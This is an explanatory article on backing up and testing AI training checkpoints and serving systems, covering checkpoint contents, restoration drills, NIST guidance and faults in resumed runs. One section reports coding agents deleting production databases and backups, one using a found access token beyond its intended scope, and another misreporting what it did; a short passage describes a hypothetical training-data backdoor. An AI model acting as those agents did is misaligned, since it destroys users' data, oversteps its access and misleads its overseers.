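# Testing backups and verifying stored snapshots in AI training and serving systems

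## What does an AI system need to save, and in what ways can a saved copy be bad?

A backup is a copy of data kept apart from a live system so that someone can rebuild the system from it. Companies that build large AI models back up finished models, unfinished training runs, datasets, and the settings under which a model answers its users. Like anyone else, they need backups because disks die, people delete the wrong folder, and intruders encrypt files. They also need them because training a large model occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and some of those processors will fail during the run. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 466 interruptions stopped Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model in 54 days, and that 419 of them were unexpected. Without a saved state, each interruption would have forced the run to start over.

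A saved copy is useful only if engineers can restore from it and its contents are sound. A file can load without error and still contain wrong numbers, or contain the right numbers along with something an attacker added.

### Snapshots, backups and replicas

A snapshot is a stored copy of a system's state at one moment, such as a saved version of a dataset or of a server's settings. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model in training. It normally contains the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts those numbers) and the current position in the training data.

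Whether a snapshot also counts as a backup depends on where it is stored and what has failed. Han and colleagues keep checkpoints in three places: the training machine's own memory, the memory of a neighbouring machine, and remote storage. The first copy survives a software crash. If the machine fails, the neighbour's copy survives. If the whole rack loses power, both in-memory copies are lost and only the remote one remains, because the design puts the neighbour in the same rack to keep copying fast.

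A replica is a second live copy that follows every change to the first, so that users can switch to it when the first goes down. It protects well against a fire in a data centre but hardly at all against a mistake, because the replica copies the mistake too. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, warns that synchronised replicas will probably all receive a wrong deletion before anyone can isolate the problem. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the most common losses that users noticed came from mistakes of this kind, in which software bugs deleted records or broke the links between them. The hardest cases involved slow, low-grade corruption that nobody discovered until weeks or months after the bug was released.

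Engineers describe a restore by its recovery time, which is how long it takes to get the system working again, and its recovery point, which is how much recent work is lost, or "how much data can you lose in a failure" in the University of Washington course slides *Data Integrity*. In an example from Google, exporting a database takes 40 minutes, so restoring the latest export can lose up to 40 minutes of changes, and loading it probably takes about as long as the export did. A full backup of the underlying file system might take hours, and restoring from it could lose hours of work, but it might be the only copy still intact after a particular failure.

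### What a training run has to save

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives a full inventory of a real checkpoint from a model with 166.7 billion parameters, or learned numbers. Three large arrays make up nearly all of it. The first holds the master copy of the weights, which training updates, at 32-bit precision. The other two belong to Adam, the optimizer that most language-model developers use or adapt. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient (which indicates how to change the parameter to reduce the model's error) and of the gradient's square. These averages, called the two moments, determine how far Adam moves the parameter at each step.

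A checkpoint meant for resuming training should include the optimizer state as well as the weights. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for making checkpoints smaller, leaving out the optimizer state can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

The remaining items take up almost no space: less than 0.1 of the 1,863 gibibytes in Tao and colleagues' example (a gibibyte is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte). They matter all the same:

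- The data-loader position records how far the run has read. Without it, the restored run repeats some of its data or skips some.
- The random-number state fixes the "random" choices still to come, such as the order in which the run shuffles its data.
- Step counters and the learning-rate schedule determine how large the next updates should be.
- The configuration and the data manifest, a list of the data files in use, tie the checkpoint to one particular experiment.

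Other teams save much the same state. *SOLAR* (2026), a system that adjusts the learning rate during training, rolls back by restoring the weights, optimizer, schedule, mixed-precision state, random-number state and data position. *CropCop* (2026) describes a far smaller model for recognising plant diseases, which had to be trained in sessions of limited length on a public computing service. Its developers also saved the exact sample offset and a fingerprint of the configuration, so that an interrupted session could not resume as a different experiment unnoticed.

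Tao and colleagues' inventory leaves out the training data and the training code. The checkpoint lists the data files but doesn't contain them. A full restore therefore requires at least three stores (checkpoints, datasets, and code with its libraries), each with its own schedule for saving and deleting. If somebody deletes an old dataset version, every checkpoint that depends on it loses data needed for a full restore, even though no checkpoint file has changed.

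Saving is also easier to demonstrate than restoring. Tao and colleagues designed their format so that a run can resume on a different arrangement of machines, as a team would want to after losing some hardware. They measured memory use during a save but report no measurements of a restore onto a different arrangement.

### How large one checkpoint is

The size follows from the number of bytes per parameter. Han and colleagues count 14: two for the 16-bit working weights that do the arithmetic, four for the 32-bit master copy, and four for each of Adam's two moments. For a model of 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3, that gives:

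| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size at 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Master copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam, average gradient | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam, average squared gradient | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 TB |

So the checkpoint is seven times the size of the 16-bit model, the same ratio that *LLMTailor* gives as a minimum. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks, lists 5.29 TB for a model of this size. The difference is probably due to units, because 5.67 trillion bytes is about 5,280 gibibytes. Tao and colleagues use only 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.86 TB here, because their software rebuilds the working weights from the master copy on loading. That saves a seventh of the space, but restoring the checkpoint then also depends on the conversion code working.

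Saving 5.67 TB checkpoints is difficult mainly because a run needs a new one so often. MLCommons starts from Meta's record of nearly eight failures a day on 16,000 accelerators (the specialised chips on which models train) and a rule of thumb that a failure should lose no more than 5% of the progress since the previous one. This requires about 20 checkpoints between failures, or 155 a day, one every 9.3 minutes. At 5.67 TB each, the run writes close to 880 TB a day. If saving is to take up less than 5% of the time, each save has about 28 seconds, which requires roughly 200 gigabytes per second. Storage that fast exists. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports a full Llama 3 405B checkpoint in under ten seconds, but on 128 servers of a national supercomputer. Models are also growing, and the benchmark's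 newer round, which StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* covers, has a category for 1.25 trillion parameters. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of that size would take up 17.5 TB.

A system can save less by storing only what has changed, which Han and colleagues call a differential checkpoint, as opposed to a full one. Writing one takes few resources, but a restore has to load the last full checkpoint and then replay every differential checkpoint since, in order. There are often tens or hundreds of these, and if one is damaged, everything restored after it is bad too.

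A developer that saves 155 checkpoints a day can't fully test them all, so it has to choose which copies to test and how thoroughly. Even the simplest check, confirming that the stored bytes are still correct, requires reading all of them. *Take a Break* (Mazzie, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the memory maker Micron, reports checkpoint writes at 6.5 gigabytes per second with a current solid-state drive. At that speed, reading one checkpoint would take about 15 minutes, and reading a day's worth would take more than 37 hours. A restoration drill, a planned rebuild that engineers score against criteria they set beforehand, takes even more resources because it has to put the state back into a working training system. MLCommons specifies 512 parallel processes for loading the 405-billion-parameter checkpoint, its estimate of the smallest reasonable system for training such a model, and each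 process normally has its own accelerator.

### What a serving system has to save

Once a model goes into service, its backup no longer needs the optimizer state or the data position. The backup takes up fewer bytes but has to include more items, and the model file is usually different from the one that training produced. Developers often quantise a model before serving it, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory and time. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes a system that helps clinicians with diagnosis, merged fine-tuned changes into a base model, converted the result to a 16-bit file of 6.18 GB, and then quantised that to 1.93 GB. Clinicians use the quantised file, so even a perfect backup of the 16-bit file would not restore the service unless the team could also repeat the quantisation exactly.

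If a system uses adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour without altering the base weights, the record also has to show which adapter ran on which version of which base model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the adapted model uses W + BA where the base model has a matrix W. B and A are two thin matrices, and only those two need storing. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner dimension of 16 together hold about 131,000. The version of the base matters because on a quantised base the sum becomes Q(W) + BA, where Q(W) is the rounded weights, and that is a different model from W + BA. The infrastructure described in *MinT* (2026), which trains and serves very large numbers of adapters, exports one fixed revision of each adapter together with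 details of the base model it fits. Training can then continue while the service stays on that revision.

The inventory also includes parts other than weights. The tokenizer splits text into numbered pieces, and with the wrong one the model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense. A retrieval index is a searchable store of documents from which some systems fetch passages before answering. The system prompt is the instruction that the operator places before every conversation, and routing rules decide which server handles which request. Keys are easy to forget, but an encrypted backup is useless if the only copy of its decryption key is lost with the live system. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards agency, recommends inventories that cover models, interfaces, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. This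 list appears in its guidance on using AI for cyber defence, but it also suits a backup plan.

Small changes in settings can seriously degrade an AI system. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt instruction to be brief. The company's programming interface and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. In one evaluation, the prompt change accounted for a 3% drop on two models. In an earlier case, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, some requests to its Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). This affected 0.8% of requests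 at first, but after a routine change to load balancing, the figure reached 16% in the worst hour.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between model and service across companies that host openly available models. Providers offering a model under the same name differed in speed, context length, supported protocols and how they report errors. The study did not test whether the answers were equally good. A backup plan needs to make the same distinction between model and service, because restoring the model file is only part of restoring the service.

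### Four ways for a copy to be bad

Even if all of this is in storage, a copy can fail in four ways. Each invented example below shows only one of them.

A copy is complete when it contains everything the restore needs, all saved from the same moment. For example, a bug might produce a checkpoint with weights and optimizer state from step 20,000 but a data position from step 19,000. Every file is present and correct for its own step, but the restored run will train on a thousand steps' worth of data twice. Partly written files are a more common danger. To guard against them, *CropCop* wrote each checkpoint under a temporary name and renamed it only once it was fully written.

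A saved copy is unchanged if its bytes are the same as the ones the system saved. The standard way to check this is to compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing a single byte gives a different hash, and with a good modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a clean-up script rewrites the line endings in a stored configuration file, the hash no longer matches, even though the change is harmless and the settings load exactly as before. The same comparison would catch a flipped bit in the weights, which may not be harmless.

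An intruder who can replace a file can often replace the hash stored beside it. Digital signatures address this problem. The developer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the data was good when it was signed. Developers usually sign a manifest, which is a single list of the hashes of all the files.

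The values in a saved copy may already have been wrong when they were saved. A copy is numerically correct when its values are those that fault-free hardware and software would have produced. One faulty chip among thousands can multiply wrongly for a few seconds without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The machines average their results, so the error reaches all of them and is stored in the next checkpoint. The checkpoint's hash will still match for as long as the file is kept. Wang (2026), which describes *SCOUT*, a system for locating such faults during training, also notes that a checkpoint can be consistent byte for byte and already contain corrupted state.

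The last property is that the copy is free of planted behaviour, which is behaviour someone has deliberately hidden in the model, its data or its files. The best-known form is a backdoor, which appears only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose a contractor slips a few hundred documents into a coding model's training data that teach the model to leave out a password check whenever a comment in the code mentions a certain customer. The hardware works, no file is missing, and the hashes and signatures match. A tester who tries the restored model will see ordinary, competent code unless a test mentions that customer.

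## How is a restoration drill designed, run and scored?

A restoration drill might count as a success if the service works again within eight hours and users lose no more than an hour of work. Without drills, a broken backup can go unnoticed for a long time because, as *Automatically test your database backups* (2017) points out, most backups never need restoring.

### Failures that only a restore exposed

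In January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was left without a usable live copy of its main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer was trying to repair the standby copy, which had fallen behind the original. The repair required an empty data folder on the standby server, but the engineer emptied the primary server's folder by mistake. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted. The team had wiped the standby earlier in the same repair, so it could not replace the primary.

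Among GitLab's other recovery methods, the main one was a nightly export of the database to Amazon's cloud storage, but the team found that storage empty. The export program came from version 9.2 of the database software while the database ran version 9.6, and the mismatch made the program stop with an error. The scheduler sent an email about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected those emails because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had not turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed its other backups were enough.

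The team recovered most of the data from a snapshot made for a different purpose. GitLab copied its database every day to a staging environment, a private version of the site where engineers try out changes. The regular copy was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer happened to have made another about six hours before the accident. That snapshot was on slow disks, and copying it back took around 18 hours. The staging copy was also incomplete, because GitLab strips out webhooks (automatic messages to outside systems) so that tests don't set them off. The team had to recover those from the original snapshot. The site permanently lost about six hours of database changes, which GitLab estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts.

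GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for testing them. Anyone who had tried to restore the nightly export would have found straight away that the storage was empty.

A more recent case shows that a backup can fail without producing an error. Mikhalev (2026), in *Backups Verified by Restore*, describes a backup script that logged "Data backup OK" in every cycle for twelve days while saving none of a team's attachments. Mikhalev maintains templates for running common server software. A new version of one template had moved the attachments from one storage program to another, but the script kept archiving the old location, which no longer received new files. An automated check opened each archive and listed its contents. It passed every time because an empty archive is a valid archive. The restore script was also broken, because it looked for the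 old storage program and stopped when it didn't find it. Forty-seven of Mikhalev's templates included restore scripts, and no test had ever run any of them.

Mikhalev also found a fault in how the scripts decided that a backup had worked. The scripts used tar, a standard archiving program that returns a number when it finishes. In the most common version of tar, a 1 can mean that a file changed while the program was reading it, which is harmless on a busy system, so the scripts accepted a 1 as success. But two in five of the backup jobs ran a smaller version of tar that also returns 1 when it can't open the output file. When Mikhalev blocked the destination, the script produced two unreadable files and logged OK for both.

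The repaired script writes each archive under a temporary name, reads it back, and only then gives it the name that a restore uses. This catches unreadable archives, but an empty archive would still pass. To catch that, the test has to compare the archive with a record of what it should contain, such as the number of attachments in the live system when the backup ran.

### What each level of test can miss

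Engineers test backups at several levels, and the cheaper ones leave more out.

| Test | What the engineers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Job-log check | Read the backup program's own report | A wrong folder, an empty or unreadable archive, a warning that never arrives |
| Hash check | Recompute each file's hash and compare it with the recorded one | Anything already missing or wrong when the program first computed the hash; lost keys; broken restore scripts |
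| Sample restore | Restore a few files or one component and open them | Faults in the parts left out; parts saved at different moments; the time a full restore takes |
| Full rebuild | Rebuild the whole system on separate machines and use it | Wrong values too small to disturb the tests; planted behaviour; kinds of failure that the drill did not simulate |

A job log records what the program did, but the program may have processed the wrong data. Hashes are much better evidence that a file hasn't changed, but Mikhalev's empty archives would still have passed a hash check. *Eleven ways a backup that "works" fails to restore*, a discussion on the forum for the backup program restic, adds a less obvious case, in which a faulty processor or memory chip corrupts the data during the backup. If that happens before the program computes the hash, the hash matches the damaged data. One participant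 says the only way to detect such damage is to compare the whole backup with the original. Restic reduces the risk by decoding and checking each piece before uploading it.

A sample restore tests the keys, scripts and file format as well as the bytes. The training system splits a large checkpoint into hundreds of files, and an engineer might load one of them. If the file loads, the format is readable and the key works. The engineer still doesn't know whether the other files come from the same training step, so the checkpoint may be incomplete.

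Some tools automate restoring a single component. Bloodraven, which manages groups of MySQL databases, can load a backup into a temporary database server on a schedule. By default, it counts the backup as verified if it loads into an empty server. This is a far better test than reading a log, but it can miss lost attachments if the application stores them outside the database, as the one in Mikhalev's template did.

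Only a full rebuild tests whether the system's parts work together. A developer that saves 155 checkpoints a day might check the logs and hashes for all of them, load a few, and rebuild the whole system a few times a year. Even a full rebuild gives little evidence about numerical correctness or planted behaviour.

### When an AI agent deletes the backups

GitLab's accident began when a person typed a command on the wrong server. Developers now let AI agents run such commands, and in several cases an agent has deleted production data and its backups.

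alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives a first-person account of one from February 2026. The writer was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file that lists what already exists. That file was still on the writer's old computer, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began creating duplicates. The writer told the agent to delete the duplicates and meanwhile copied the old state file across. The agent began using that file, then ran a command that destroys everything Terraform has on its list. The list now described the production system of a course platform, with two and a half years of students' work.

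The automated snapshots disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that the customer couldn't see and had restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. The writer takes the blame for letting the agent run destructive commands and for never testing the restore from end to end. The agent had earlier advised keeping the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but the writer overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

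Two months later, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blames a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) for deleting the database and its volume-level backups in a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

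The backups still existed. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Railway recovered the database, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware, though Abdelwahab doesn't explain which copy it used. Railway has since changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, during which customers can undo them. Its dashboard already worked that way, but the agent had bypassed it.

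Antipov (2026) reports in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. The developer recovered only part of the data from backups.

Both full recoveries depended on the provider having access to a copy that the customer could not reach, which is not something to plan on. A backup that the live system's own credentials can delete is barely separate from that system, even on a different disk. After the February deletion, alexeyondata set up backups outside Terraform's control, turned on deletion protection, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

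Agents' own accounts of such accidents need checking too. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a user's database. The user told Fortune (2025) that the agent's statement about the deletion had been wrong and that it would have been better to challenge it. Reports that blame an agent can also be wrong. In October 2026, a story spread that a rogue agent had deleted the edited footage of a Swedish reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup. The series needed a complete re-edit, and its premiere slipped to 2027.

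### Running a drill

Practitioners' accounts suggest that the first step in a full drill is to choose which failure to simulate, because that determines which copies the team may use. If the drill simulates a dead disk, the team can switch to a replica. If it simulates an intruder or a runaway agent with an administrator's credentials, the team should treat every copy those credentials could delete as lost. An AI developer might also simulate the loss of a rack during training, the deletion of an old dataset version, or a locked cloud account.

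Next the team writes down the pass criteria: the longest acceptable recovery time, the largest acceptable loss of recent work, the functions that must work, and who will judge the result. It should base these on what the organisation can tolerate. If it sets them after the drill, it will be tempted to call any result a success. GitLab's recovery would have failed both limits in the example above, eight hours for recovery time and one hour for lost work.

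The team then builds an isolated environment, partly to protect the live system from the drill. Bloodraven gives each test restore its own storage and its own temporary server, which other machines can't reach. Restricting outgoing connections is just as important, because a restored copy may try to resume its old work. GitLab removed the webhooks from its staging data for this reason. A restored AI agent might still have permission to send email or make payments, and a restored job scheduler might rerun training jobs that finished weeks ago. The team can prevent this by blocking outgoing traffic and replacing real credentials with test ones.

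Isolation also keeps the team from relying on the system that is supposed to be gone. The team has to fetch the copies and keys without using the live system, ideally starting from a clean computer and instructions stored elsewhere. One participant in the restic discussion had seen a backup whose passphrase existed only on the machine that had been backed up. The owner was lucky that the machine was only down for a few days of maintenance. An AI team might discover that its recovery instructions are on an internal website, or that its software libraries come from an internal server that is also gone in the scenario. If anyone has to look something up on the live system, the drill has revealed a fault, even if the rest of the restore works.

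The team restores the parts in order of dependency, so that each part finds what it needs already in place. For an AI system that does both training and serving, the order might be:

1. Accounts, decryption keys and network access
2. Machines and storage
3. Code, libraries and system settings, in the recorded versions
4. Datasets and their manifests
5. The training checkpoint, and the served model with its tokenizer and adapters
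6. Retrieval index, system prompt and routing rules
7. User traffic, a little at a time

Before reopening the site, GitLab's team took the easily forgotten step of adding 100,000 to the counters that number new records, so that no new record could receive a number already used before the accident. Training runs have a similar problem, because a run that resumes from step 19,000 after already passing step 20,000 will reach step 20,000 again. It may then overwrite the earlier checkpoint or leave two different checkpoints with the same label.

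Then the team tests whether the restored system works. The nightly test that alexeyondata built after the February deletion creates a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the database starts and answers queries, but the other tables could be empty. A stronger test records every table's row count at backup time and checks that the counts match after the restore. Restored training runs and model services need further tests, because a model that loads may not continue the same run or give users the same quality of answer.

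Someone records times and losses throughout the drill. The clock should start when the failure occurs, not when copying begins, because much of the delay may come from finding the right people or getting permission. In alexeyondata's case, Amazon confirmed within about 90 minutes of the deletion that a snapshot existed, and almost all of the remaining time was spent waiting for Amazon to restore it. To measure the recovery point, the team compares the time of the newest record in the restored system with the time of the simulated failure.

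Restore times also depend heavily on where the backups are stored. GitLab's slow disks were limited to about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, copying the 5.67 TB checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model would take almost nine days. Few developers would keep checkpoints on storage that slow, but many might move old ones to cheaper storage. A drill that restores only the newest checkpoint from the fastest disks would greatly underestimate how long the others take to restore.

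Finally, the team repairs what failed and repeats the drill. GitLab's list of repairs included hourly snapshots in place of daily ones, automated tests of database recovery, monitoring for backups, and an owner for data safety. GitLab also planned clearer labels to show engineers which server they were using. The second drill should start from the beginning, since a repair to one step can break a later one.

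### What a run of successful restores shows

A single successful restore shows only that one copy worked once. To learn about the other copies, a team can restore a random sample. If a fraction p of all restores would fail, the chance that n independent restores all succeed is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance that 59 restores all succeed is 0.95^59, or about 4.85%, and it is lower still at higher failure rates. If all 59 succeed, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.1%.

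The same formula gives the limits for other sample sizes:

| Restores, all successful | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | above 53% |
| 12 | above 22% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

After a year without a failure, a team that runs one drill a quarter still can't rule out that half of its restores would fail. To support a 5% limit on the failure rate, it needs 59 restores without a failure, which would take almost five years of monthly drills. If the team decides at the start to tolerate one failure, it needs 93 restores to support the same limit.

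Sampling whole checkpoints is possible but slow. At about 15 minutes each, reading 59 of them would take more than 14 hours, not including the time to load them into a training system.

The calculation also assumes that the restores are independent and representative, and often they aren't. Mikhalev's twelve days of backups all had the same fault, because the script archived the wrong location each time. Testing the other eleven after properly testing one, which would have exposed the problem, would have added almost nothing. Differential checkpoints aren't independent either, because many of them need the same full checkpoint. A representative sample should include old and new copies from every storage location and every kind of snapshot.

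A single change can also make a clean record out of date. If Mikhalev had restored the attachments successfully 59 times before the template changed storage programs, those restores would not have shown whether backups made afterwards worked. Teams should therefore run a new drill after any major change to the software, storage or keys. The 5% also applies only to failures that the test can detect. If a restore passes whenever the model loads, 59 passes don't show whether the model's values are correct.

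### What NIST asks for

NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve and leaves the methods to the organisation. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to AI. This preliminary draft, numbered IR 8596, proposes a priority for each outcome in three areas: securing AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend") and resisting attacks that use AI ("Thwart"). The ratings run from 1 to 3, and 1 seems to be the most urgent, since the draft assigns it to outcomes such as protecting stored data and training staff.

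Three of the outcomes bear directly on drills:

| Outcome | What it asks for | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR.DS-11 | Create, protect, maintain and test backups | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| RC.RP-03 | Verify backups before restoring from them | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| RC.RP-05 | Verify what has been restored and confirm that the system works normally | 3 | 3 | 2 |

None of the nine ratings is a 1, whereas protecting stored data (PR.DS-01) is rated 1 for both securing AI systems and using them in defence.

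For PR.DS-11, Megas and colleagues say an AI backup should include validated model versions, clean training datasets and configuration files. They want organisations to test these backups regularly so that they can recover quickly from data poisoning or a compromised model. This goes beyond ordinary backup advice because somebody has to establish that a model is "validated" or a dataset "clean" before storing it, which a backup program can't do.

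For RC.RP-03, the draft recommends regular tests of backups and earlier models for "concept drift or other forms of model degradation". Concept drift means that the world has changed since the model was trained, so answers that used to be right are now wrong. An old fraud detector restored from an intact file might still miss the kinds of fraud that criminals have invented since. Testing under RC.RP-03 therefore has to establish, before the model is restored, that it is still good enough to use as well as that the file is intact. The draft also warns that a model's data may have caused the incident, in which case restoring the same data would bring the problem back.

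The draft's most demanding advice on RC.RP-05 is in its section on cyber defence. Before declaring a restored system normal, an organisation should check the models and training data for leftover poisoning and confirm that measures such as accuracy and the false alarm rate are back at their expected levels. The section on securing AI systems notes only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. This difference is hard to justify, because a poisoned customer-service model needs the same check as a poisoned intrusion detector. A developer would do well to apply the stricter advice to both.

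According to a related outcome in the draft, RC.RP-01, simple recoveries may need only a restore from backup, while the most complicated may require retraining the model completely. A drill that simulates poisoning should therefore allow for the possibility that no stored model is safe to use, in which case the datasets and training code matter more than the checkpoints.

For these outcomes, Megas and colleagues set no interval between tests, no sample size and no pass mark, so an organisation could restore one small model a year and reasonably say that it tests its backups regularly. The draft may become more specific. Public comments closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later that year. That draft does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, although it might have a different name, because NIST now writes "super intelligence" in places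 where it used to write "artificial intelligence".

Guidance specifically for model developers is at an earlier stage. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents as future work.

### What AI developers have published

There is little public evidence about AI developers' restoration drills. The detailed accounts of failed and successful restores come mainly from people who run databases and websites. Developers of large models have published more about how often training stops and how quickly they can save a checkpoint. If any of them has released scored results from a full restoration drill, the results are not widely known.

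Restarts during training provide some evidence that a run can be restored. Meta's engineers had to restart the Llama 3 run many times, which is far more practice than most database teams get. But they still had their usual storage, code, datasets and keys, and would normally have loaded a very recent checkpoint. A company can become very good at that kind of restart without knowing whether it could rebuild the run from its off-site copies after losing the cloud account that holds everything else.

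## How can one tell that a restored training run is the same run?

A checkpoint can load without an error and still start a different run. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe software that Amazon uses to check training setups before its teams rely on them. They tested 13 combinations of a recent model and a training framework (the program that spreads training across many processors) and found five faults in how runs resumed. Each fault gave the resumed run a state that differed from the saved one, and training continued without an error message.

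The faults affected the learning-rate schedule, the data position, the optimizer's step count and an embedding table, the part of a model that turns pieces of text into numbers. In one case, the optimizer for the model GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count. The resumed run's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, then differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%. The losses of repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

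### What can change when a run resumes

Losing the step count does damage because Adam uses it to correct its two moments, the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides the first by 1 − β₁^t and the second by 1 − β₂^t, where t is the number of steps so far and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. Adam then moves each weight in proportion to the corrected average gradient divided by the square root of the corrected average squared gradient.

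Adam corrects its two moments by dividing them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the step count. Late in a run, both divisors are practically 1, but they become much smaller if a restore brings back the moments and restarts t at 1. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open language models, gives β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. With those values, Adam divides the average gradient by 0.1 and the square root of the average squared gradient by about 0.22, so the first update is about 2.2 times too large. The error nearly disappears within ten steps, but by then the weights differ from those of the original run. With β₂ = 0.999, another common value, the first update is only about a third of its proper size, and updates stay too small for more than a thousand steps.

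Losing the moments themselves also harms training. In *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, Mitra (2026) repeatedly interrupted the training of a small language model. Restoring the full state each time gave exactly the same result as training without interruptions. Discarding the optimizer state at frequent short breaks raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 24.86 to 25.61.

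Developers sometimes discard this state on purpose. Partway through training its largest model, the K2-Horizon team changed the mix of data, kept only the weights and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps. The average loss was 0.88 just before the change and 1.10 over the next 100 steps, though the new data may account for some of that rise. The team treated this as a new phase with its own step counter, and developers should record such changes the same way.

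Other faults can be hard to see in the final result. In tests on an image classifier, Mitra tied the learning-rate schedule to clock time, so the learning rate kept falling while training was stopped. Accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 87.3% for a schedule that counted only training time, a difference within the noise. Uninterrupted training reached 88.1%. Mitra attributes the lower accuracy of the interrupted runs to the data reader, which restarted in each session and changed the order of the images.

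Because final scores can hide a fault, engineers should check each part of the state directly:

| Fault on resuming | What it changes | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost optimizer moments | Size and direction of the next updates | The moments after loading |
| Reset step count | Adam's correction of its moments | The optimizer's own counter |
| Reset random-number state | Later shuffles, and which parts of the model training randomly switches off | The generator's state |
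| Wrong data position | Which examples the run repeats or skips | A log of the examples in each batch |
| Shifted learning-rate schedule | Size of every later update | The learning rate at each step |
| Shards from different steps | Which weights and moments belong together | The step number stored in each shard |

A shard is the piece of a checkpoint that one processor or machine saves.

### Saving every machine's state or none

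Borrill (2026), in *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure*, estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model in training might have at least 4,000 separately saved pieces. If each piece has a 99.99% chance of reaching storage, the chance that all 4,000 do is 0.9999^4000, or about 67%. Borrill assumed the 99.99% figure rather than measuring it, and also assumed that the pieces fail independently. The example still shows why operators of a large run should expect some saves to be incomplete.

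A partial save does harm only if the software later treats it as complete. Suppose half the machines load weights from step 20,250 and the other half load them from step 20,000. Adam then computes an update that no uninterrupted run would have made. Borrill shows this from Adam's equations but doesn't measure the damage. If one of Adam's running averages is one step out of date, it may make little difference, but combining weights saved hundreds of steps apart could disrupt the model badly.

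Writing each file under a temporary name and then renaming it, as *CropCop* did, protects a single file. It isn't enough for thousands of files, because a crash can come after the software has renamed only some of them. A distributed save therefore needs one final action that makes the whole checkpoint valid:

1. All machines finish the same optimizer step and copy their state before the next update changes it.
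2. Each machine writes its shards to a temporary location and waits until storage confirms that they are safe.
3. Each machine reports its step number, with the size and hash of every file, to a coordinator.
4. The coordinator checks that every expected shard has arrived and that all the step numbers match.
5. The coordinator commits the checkpoint by writing one small file that lists the shards, again under a temporary name that it then changes to the final one.
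6. Only after the commit does the system delete older checkpoints.

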